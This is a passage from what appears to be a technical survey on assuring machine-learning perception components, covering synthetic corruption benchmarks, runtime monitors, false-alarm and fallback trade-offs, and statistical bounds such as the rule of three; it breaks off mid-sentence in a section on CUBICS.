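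Photographs taken in real fog are expensive to collect and label, so researchers often add artificial fog to images they already have. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the standard set of artificially corrupted images, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It has fifteen types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five severities. These corruptions are covariate shifts by design, because they change the image but not its label.

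Corrupted images are still difficult for image classifiers. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), six classifiers averaged 61.9% accuracy across six types of corruption at five severities, with individual models' averages ranging from 54% to 70%.

Researchers disagree about whether such scores predict performance in real weather. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, once on images with artificial corruptions and once on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, average performance on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.759. They concluded that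 researchers do not need to collect real images of bad weather.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, so models that are better at everything raise the correlation. Taori and colleagues first subtracted the part of performance that general accuracy could explain. Testing two models in artificial fog could well show which is better but little about which loses less performance in real fog.

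The results for individual conditions also undermine the broad conclusion. The correlation between artificial and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog. It was 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. A test with artificial fog would therefore be poor evidence of how the pedestrian detector performs on the foggy coast.

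Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that whether robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts depends on which corruptions the test includes. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, putting two in the same group if training on one improved robustness to the other. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. A test with six corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better when it took one from each group than when it took three from each of two groups. For the re-collected ImageNet images, the average correlation was 0.751 with the first kind of test and 0.691 with the second.

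More recent work tries to make the corruptions more realistic. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) argues that hand-written transformations miss much of the variety in real weather, and instead uses generative models that learn from real corrupted images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range seen in real weather. It acknowledges that this does not show whether a model that performs well in artificial weather will also perform well in real weather. Artificial weather can still be useful in training. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), training with it helped a monitor recognise real heavy weather.

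### A robot's safety critic in changed surroundings

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a safety critic, a learned component whose only purpose is safety, on a robot that learns a task by trial and error. Before each movement, the critic estimates the risk of a later accident and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or uncertainty is too high, a separate recovery program takes over and moves the robot somewhere safer.

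The critic was tested on three tasks, first under its training conditions and then with changes to the scene. A run is unsafe if it ends in an accident, such as a dropped block or excessive force. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages in the last two columns, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | What changed | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
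| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | Camera views; position and alignment of the stack | 0.93 → 0.80 | 92% → 73% | 94% → 88% |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg (simulated) | Position and orientation of the nut and peg | 0.75 → 0.65 | 66% → 48% | 83% → 83% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real robot) | New objects, cable layouts and visual surroundings | 0.84 → 0.74 | 82% → 57% | 86% → 91% |

The critic became more permissive in unfamiliar surroundings. Its balanced accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points, which understates the problem because most of the loss was in detecting danger. On the real robot, the share of unsafe runs it missed rose from 18% to 43%, while it raised fewer false alarms.

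The uncertainty estimate was meant to help with this, but in the changed USB scene it raised the share of unsafe runs detected only from 54% to 57%, although it greatly reduced false alarms. Shithil and Liu still found their critic more accurate than the alternatives in every setting. In three-hour training sessions on the real robot, it reduced unsafe events from 35 to 15 compared with an earlier method. They state that the critic does not guarantee zero violations.

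In the block task, the camera views and the stack changed together, and there is no separate result for either, so it is unclear which change reduced performance. This matters because the remedies differ, and a factory can bolt a camera in place more easily than it can keep every stack aligned. Moving the camera may also be more than a covariate shift, since the same image can then correspond to a different distance between the gripper and the block.

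Results can vary widely depending on which change is tested. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports scores for a robot controller that ranged from 0.85 under one visual change to 0.21 under one of the changes to how the task unfolds. A single "robustness" score would hide this variation, and it would not show whether a shift had changed the goal an agent pursues.

### Easy questions, repeated and varied

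Experiments on language models can use much smaller changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

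The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. On this score, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored below 20%.

Passing a family requires sixteen correct answers in a row, so a model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, which means that the errors cluster. The models are almost perfectly reliable on most families and fail repeatedly on a few. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) adds that misjudged positions and directions make up 31% and miscounted objects 23%.

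The stricter score combines the effects of covariate shift and randomness. Each variation is a small covariate shift. Repeating a question involves no shift, so a different answer comes from randomness in how the model generates text. Pai's argument about the taxiway detector, that a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, therefore doesn't hold for a model used in this way.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. It also doesn't show how often a user would ask such a question.

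### Reproducing a shift before the answers arrive

All these experiments use changes that researchers chose in advance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from changes observed in a running system and estimates the loss in performance before the correct answers are known. One of its examples is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave and can check a prediction only after 37 days.

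If the recorded listening time of many subscribers drops to zero, they may have stopped listening. In that case, $p(x)$ has changed and more of them will probably leave. Alternatively, a database lookup may have failed while they kept listening as usual. A recorded zero then no longer indicates the same chance of leaving, which is a concept shift in the model's recorded inputs.

Importance weighting handles the change in behaviour but not the failed lookup. In a simulation, its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) was wrong by 0.01 when behaviour changed and by 0.16 when the lookup failed. When the lookup failed, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

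The method of Leest and colleagues reproduces both changes on old data with known answers:

1. Use the system's logs to find which steps in the data processing have changed, such as how many lookups now fail.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old data at the same rate.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the result and count the errors.

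They tested the method on twelve datasets from TableShift, which resembles WILDS but contains tables instead of images, and on three other prediction tasks. When they made data go missing in TableShift, the method's estimate of accuracy was wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. When data were missing for a model that predicts loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score than the method did.

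A simulated twelve-week run of the music service shows the method's value and its limits. In week 6, the largest visible change was that the profile lookup was failing for many subscribers. Repairing it would have gained little, while a less conspicuous error in the payment data did more harm. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the previous week, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish, and none of the changes they had reproduced accounted for the fall.

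Engineers could run the same calculation with an assumed fault rate before a fault occurs, and earlier methods already simulate faults listed at design time. This would suit a component with a few measured inputs, such as the helicopter weight estimator, if one of its sensors might start to send old values. It is harder to do for a camera, because the doubts about artificial corruptions also apply to fog added to old images.

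### Benchmark errors and safety targets

The error rates in these experiments far exceed what safety targets allow. The record-setting ImageNet model in *Xray-Visual Models* is wrong on about one image in ten, though some of those errors come from faulty labels. The best language models miss 2% to 4% of easy questions that their developers selected for difficulty. By comparison, Pai's limit for the taxiway system was two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

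The comparison is not quite fair, because a system can combine many fallible outputs, as Pai's does with its twelve images of each sign. But combining outputs helps much less when errors cluster, as they did when the language models failed repeatedly on the same families of questions.

Benchmarks are also too small to confirm that a model meets such targets. If a model made no errors on 10,000 independent images, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000, which would not show that the model meets Pai's limit. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million error-free cases, or about 180 million if testers had to confirm it separately for each of the sixty combinations of weather, light and road.

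## Experiments on monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

When a component makes more errors than its safety target allows, engineers can leave it unchanged and add a runtime monitor, which watches the component's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject a result or trigger a fallback. A monitor helps only if the results it rejects are wrong more often than those it accepts, and if the system can do something better than use a rejected result.

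### How the main monitors work

The simplest monitors check operating conditions against fixed rules. If the operational design domain (ODD) limits a drone to heights between 20 and 50 metres, the monitor reads the height from a positioning sensor and rejects camera images taken outside that range. Engineers can read and verify such rules, but each condition needs its own sensor.

Other monitors calculate statistics from the image itself. Torens, Jünger and colleagues use four in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025): average brightness, average colour saturation, entropy (which is low when an image has little contrast) and the share of pixels on an edge. They fit a distribution to each statistic over the training images and reject new images with extreme values. Separate checks can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values,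 so they also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's statistics are from the average while allowing for correlations between them.

A neural network converts each image into lists of internal numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. One kind of monitor stores the features of the training images and rejects a new image if its features are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour among the stored ones. A box monitor groups the stored features into clusters, draws the smallest box that contains each cluster and rejects any image whose features fall outside all the boxes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check that rejects a prediction if the features the network normally relies on are missing.

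Confidence monitors use only the output. A classifier usually gives each class a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and the monitor rejects the result if the highest score is too low. A high score does not guarantee that the input is familiar, as the aeroplane mistaken for a cat or dog showed.

Reconstruction monitors use a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor rejects an image when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

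Rule checks and box monitors accept or reject an input. Most other monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold for rejection. A stricter threshold catches more errors but discards more correct results.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures of this trade-off. In the simplest version, each result is either right or wrong:

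- Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects the result.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts the result.
- Availability cost is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects the result.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's failure rate without a monitor. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of inputs that the monitor rejects. The failure rate among accepted results is therefore

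$$\frac{\text{residual hazard}}{1 - \text{safety gain} - \text{availability cost}}$$

Suppose a component is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 150 images, including 50 of the errors. The safety gain is 5% (50 errors caught), the residual hazard is 15% (150 errors missed) and the availability cost is 10% (100 correct outputs rejected). Of the 850 accepted images, 17.6% are errors. Rejecting 150 images at random would catch about 30 errors, so the monitor catches about 20 more. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are averages over the distribution of inputs, so they change when that distribution changes.

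### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on runway detection during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that did not match the true outline closely enough.

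The monitors ran one after another. An ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor then checked the four image statistics that Torens and colleagues use and rejected the image if any was extreme. Finally, a box monitor compared the detector's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other three.

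| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
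| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with an accepted error from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, which is nearly two in five of the detector's correct results.

Most of the reduction came from using fewer images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 12.0%, so the monitors' choice of images accounts for only 1.5 percentage points of the improvement. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images rejected by the box monitor, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the image statistics. The last two figures are barely above the detector's overall error rate. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors removed another 13% of images without making the detector more reliable on those accepted.

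Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because combining them gives nearly the sum of their separate safety gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors catching errors independently at the observed rates would together have caught 51% of the errors, and the real ones caught 48%. A better justification for the ODD monitor is that the safety case doesn't cover images from outside the landing cone. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitored system rejects too many images for safety-critical use.

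### A residual hazard of zero

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three severities. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The image statistics appeared to do extremely well, leaving no residual hazard in six of the fifteen tests.

In those six tests, however, the safety gain and the availability cost add up to between 99.8% and 100%, so the monitor rejected nearly every image. Any monitor can achieve zero residual hazard by rejecting everything. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that lets nothing through makes a network safe but useless. The table shows two of the six tests and two others.

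| Corruption and severity (1 to 3) | Error rate without a monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Defocus blur, 2 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Fog, 3 | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

With mild noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Frosted blur almost doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected about the same share of images as it had without corruption. The error rate among the accepted images was 40.6%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The four statistics measure how different an image looks, which can poorly predict how difficult it is for the detector.

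Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the box monitor caught only about one in seventeen of these errors. Dario and colleagues explain that corruption disturbs the internal features the monitor relies on. They recommend filtering out obviously unfamiliar images first and using the box monitor on the rest.

### Is unfamiliarity a good proxy for error?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, not by how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. To show the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector. They knew which images to reject because they had built the test sets by adding unfamiliar images to ordinary test images.

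Some of the added images showed new classes, which the classifier could not get right. Even in those tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also misclassified familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the added images were blurred, pixelated or brightened, or contained small changes designed to cause errors. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 scenarios and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors.

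The figure of 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the researchers added. Take a classifier that is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 6% of the errors. If only 1% do, it misses 86%, because most errors then come from familiar images. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare in ordinary operation, so unfamiliarity is an even worse proxy for error there than in these experiments.

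Guérin and colleagues also found a way to improve box monitors slightly. Developers usually fit the boxes to all the training images, including the few that the network misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images makes the boxes tighter, and doing so raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues used this technique in their runway experiment. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose rejection thresholds, likewise counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

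### Training a monitor on the errors themselves

Developers who care mainly about errors can train a monitor to predict them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for an object detector used to find people. They labelled a training image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

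The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe images. On familiar kinds of photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. When three standard OOD methods were used instead, it found only about 65% in the accepted images. The probability that a monitor gave a random unsafe image a worse score than a random safe one was 93% for the new monitor and 53% to 54% for the OOD methods, which is little better than chance.

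The monitor only withholds images, so the 84.5% does not mean that the system finds more people. The people in the withheld images still need some other protection. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, since a single missed person makes an image unsafe. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the resulting delay for later work.

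The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found 29.1% of people without a monitor. In accepted images, it found 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with the best OOD method. In bad weather alone, the most relevant condition for a car, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives 85% for both familiar and new visual domains.

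This weakness supports the usual reply to Guérin and colleagues that a cautious system should reject unfamiliar inputs anyway. Testers measured the component's failure rate on familiar inputs, so the safety case cannot rely on the component being correct on unfamiliar ones. The same applies to a monitor trained on known errors. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle and accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice.

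The two positions are compatible. The number of errors caught is the right measure of how well a monitor works, but a lack of evidence is a good reason to reject an input even if the component's answer might be right. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs, however, depends on a detector that recognises them. The frosted blur shows that a detector can fail to do so, and the theorems described earlier rule out a general guarantee that it will succeed.

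### A flight test of an ODD monitor

Rule checks avoid this difficulty when the relevant conditions can be measured. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center flew a drone over an airfield to simulate an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the landing pad. Mannequins represented people. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke at least one of these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

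The team recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587. Across the labelled images, 74% of the detector's reports were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Inside the ODD, these figures were 96% and 87%.

This difference is much larger than in the runway experiment, where the detector was wrong on 19.6% of images inside the landing cone and 22.4% of those outside it. An ODD monitor improves accuracy only if the component performs worse outside the limits. The conditions outside the limits were far more extreme in the flight test, and the size of the gain depends on how many such flights the team chose to make. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight.

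For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between these values would have perfectly separated the images taken with tape from those taken without it. However, the tape produced only one kind of blur, and the team identified the gap from the recorded images. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so the flights could not test whether rejecting images makes landings safer.

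### Statistical distances in a risk model

A rejection can also be one piece of evidence among several. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow one driven by a person. A learned component reads speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML then compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign that the component reported.

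SafeML uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It calculates a p-value for this distance in each of the red, green and blue channels, and flags the image if any p-value is 1% or lower. The flag, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors are inputs to a Bayesian network, which is a model of how uncertain quantities affect one another. The network calculates the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

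Without SafeML, the network could indicate a fully safe state when the component had misread a sign and the vehicle was speeding. In a case with normal speed and distance, a SafeML flag raised the probability of critical failure from 4% to 54%, and the system switched to adaptive cruise control. Critical failure was the most likely state in all eight flagged cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, whatever the speed, so the flag largely determined the outcome.

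The component had read the sign correctly in two of those eight cases. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe, but they tested mainly misread signs and report no false-alarm rate for ordinary signs. That rate could be high because one photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands pooled together, so a statistical test may find a significant difference even when nothing is wrong.

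### False alarms when the hazard is rare

Hazardous errors should be far rarer in operation than errors in these experiments, which makes the false-alarm rate critical. Suppose that one camera frame in 10,000 contains a hazardous error, and that a monitor catches 95% of these errors but also rejects 5% of all other frames. In a million frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazardous errors and raise 49,995 false alarms, or about 526 for each hazardous error caught. At ten frames per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

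If $h$ is the share of hazardous frames, $t$ the share of them that the monitor catches and $a$ the false-alarm rate on other frames, then

$$\text{false alarms per hazard caught} = \frac{a\,(1-h)}{t\,h}$$

Catching every hazard would only reduce the number of false alarms per hazard caught from 526 to 500. Reducing it to one would require the false-alarm rate to fall from 5% to about one frame in 10,500. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 31,500 independent safe frames with no false alarms. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this helps less if the cause of the false alarms, such as fog or glare, lasts for many frames.

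In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used real driving images to train several monitors to predict, from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image statistics, when an object detector would miss a car stopped ahead. These misses occurred in roughly 0.5% of frames. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of them but rejected 77% of all frames, so it was only slightly better than rejecting frames at random. It raised about 160 false alarms for each miss it caught.

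Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses readable rules about driving conditions, gave false alarms on only 3.2% of frames but caught none of the hazardous misses. They argue that a monitor could add little because they had already limited the detector to conditions in which it was reliable. The test contained only about 2,300 frames and therefore around a dozen hazards, which is too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

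Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The right maximum depends on how rare the hazard is and on what happens after each alarm.

### What a fallback must be able to do

A rejection reduces harm only if the fallback is safer than using the rejected result. Let $q$ be the share of rejected results that are wrong, which equals the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost. If a wrong result causes harm $H$ on average and a right one causes none, rejection reduces average harm when the fallback's average harm is less than $qH$.

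For the three runway monitors together, $q$ is 24%, so the fallback is worthwhile if it does less than about a quarter of the harm of a wrong detection. In the rare-hazard example, $q$ is one in 527, so the fallback must do less than about one five-hundredth of the harm of the hazard. Slowing down gently might meet that condition, but emergency braking on a busy motorway might well not.

Guerin and colleagues showed how much the fallback matters in 53 simulated drives with various image faults. In each drive, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and any alarm from the monitor stopped the car for the rest of the run. The monitor's frame-by-frame results were good, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But 15% of the drives would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of these accidents while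 cutting the cars' moving time by 80%. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 6.5% per frame would stop about half the cars within ten frames. The simulated cars also stopped instantly, which real cars cannot do.

Rejecting an input can make a system more dangerous. In another of their experiments, a drone that had lost its position had to choose an emergency landing zone from a camera image. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 80.5% when the researchers scored each candidate zone separately, but only 10.8% when they scored the place where the drone would land. Sometimes the monitor rejected a good zone and left the drone with a worse one.

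The air taxi has more options. Torens and colleagues suggest that it could hover and look again, fly to another landing pad or hand control to a human pilot. Hovering uses up the battery. They also warn that an attacker who triggered false alarms in several places at once could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land. A pilot needs time to take over, so they propose warning the pilot before the aircraft reaches the edge of the ODD. The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the rejection. If fog hides a person from the camera, a remote pilot watching the same feed may not see the person either.

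## Statistics from operation: how much does a good record prove?

A component in operation receives real inputs in their natural proportions, so engineers can count its failures without guessing the operational profile. They still have to turn that count into a bound on the failure rate. The simplest case is a record with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Failure rates that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time are implausible. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so with 95% confidence

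$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a component completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000. One failure in the record raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require the rule and that it also works for subgroups, such as a single age group. Because the rule gives an upper limit, it can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. The same question applies to a car's operating record, because the car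 may not log pedestrians it fails to detect.

### How far an automated car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

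Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ the true rate of the automated cars, the distance needed is

$$n = \lambda \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that are 20% safer, the test requires 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it requires 5 billion, but would miss the difference half the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to detect.

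| What the cars must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| That they are 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

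Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Comparing crash rates is more practical, and published rates now exist for cars in service. The benchmark for human drivers is uncertain. The fatality rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and police records miss many injuries and crashes.

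The calculation also treats all miles alike. The human rate is an average over every kind of road, weather and driver in the country. Kalra and Paddock chose it because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they note that a more limited car would need a different benchmark. If a fleet drove 275 million miles through dry suburbs without a death, that record would provide almost no evidence about how safely it drives in snow.

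### Estimating reliability cell by cell

To use the record for anything other than the average, engineers have to break it down. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the same sum as before, $R = \sum_s P(s)\,r(s)$, but with cells far smaller than a situation such as rain at night. Their method has four steps:

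1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Fit a smooth density to recorded inputs to estimate how often operation will land in each cell.
3. Run the model on random points in each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability of use, add up the results, and carry the uncertainty through.

In their worked example, Dong and colleagues used a model that sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, because the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. The average failure rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%, because the model tended to fail near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

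The model's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness, but the treatment of cells without labelled data may also contribute. Step 3 requires the correct answer for each cell, and if a cell has no labelled data, the method uses the majority vote of the model's own answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score. Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the model beats random guessing in every cell, which is part of what an assessment ought to establish.

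Their upper confidence bound, 0.4899%, also looks too low. It follows from their formula only if the figure they list as a variance is really a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

Images have far too many possible cells for this approach. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the density of use in that compressed form, and test only a random sample of small regions around real images. They also assume that the recorded data have the same proportions as operation, but acknowledge that this assumption often fails because developers tend to balance training data across classes.

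### Reweighting a clean record

If the profile changes, engineers can keep the cells' failure rates and replace the weights, as in the fog example. A record without failures gives only upper limits on those rates, so the reweighting has to use the limits. Let $n_s$ be the number of past trials in situation $s$ and $q_s$ its share of future use. By the same argument as the rule of three, a clean record is compatible with any failure rates for which $\sum_s n_s r_s \le 3$. The future failure rate $\sum_s q_s r_s$ is highest when all the failures that the record allows are in the situation with the largest $q_s/n_s$. With 95% confidence,

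$$R_{\text{new}} \le 3 \max_s \frac{q_s}{n_s}$$

If the profile has not changed, every $q_s/n_s$ equals $1/n$ and this is the ordinary rule of three.

Suppose a shuttle bus's obstacle detector has handled 300,000 obstacles without a failure: 270,000 by day, 29,700 at night and 300 in snow. This record gives an upper bound of one in 100,000 on its failure rate. The operator wants to run the bus in a mountain town where 60% of obstacles will appear by day, 30% at night and 10% in snow. The values of $q_s/n_s$ are about 2 in a million for day, 10 in a million for night and 333 in a million for snow. The bound becomes one in 1,000, a hundred times weaker, because it now depends on the 300 obstacles in snow. Restoring the original bound would take a total of 30,000 failure-free trials in snow and 90,000 at night.

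Now suppose that 1% of obstacles in the town will appear in a tunnel, and the old route had no tunnels. As with the delivery robots, the record sets no limit on the failure rate in tunnels, so the bound rises to 1.1%, and more driving on the old route cannot reduce it below 1%. The operator can test the bus in tunnels, keep it out of them, or assume that tunnels resemble night driving, though the record cannot be used to check that assumption.

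### A belief and an uncertainty for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to show which situations have too little data. They want to run a component in shadow mode, where it processes live inputs without controlling anything, and keep a separate tally for each situation. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, they calculate

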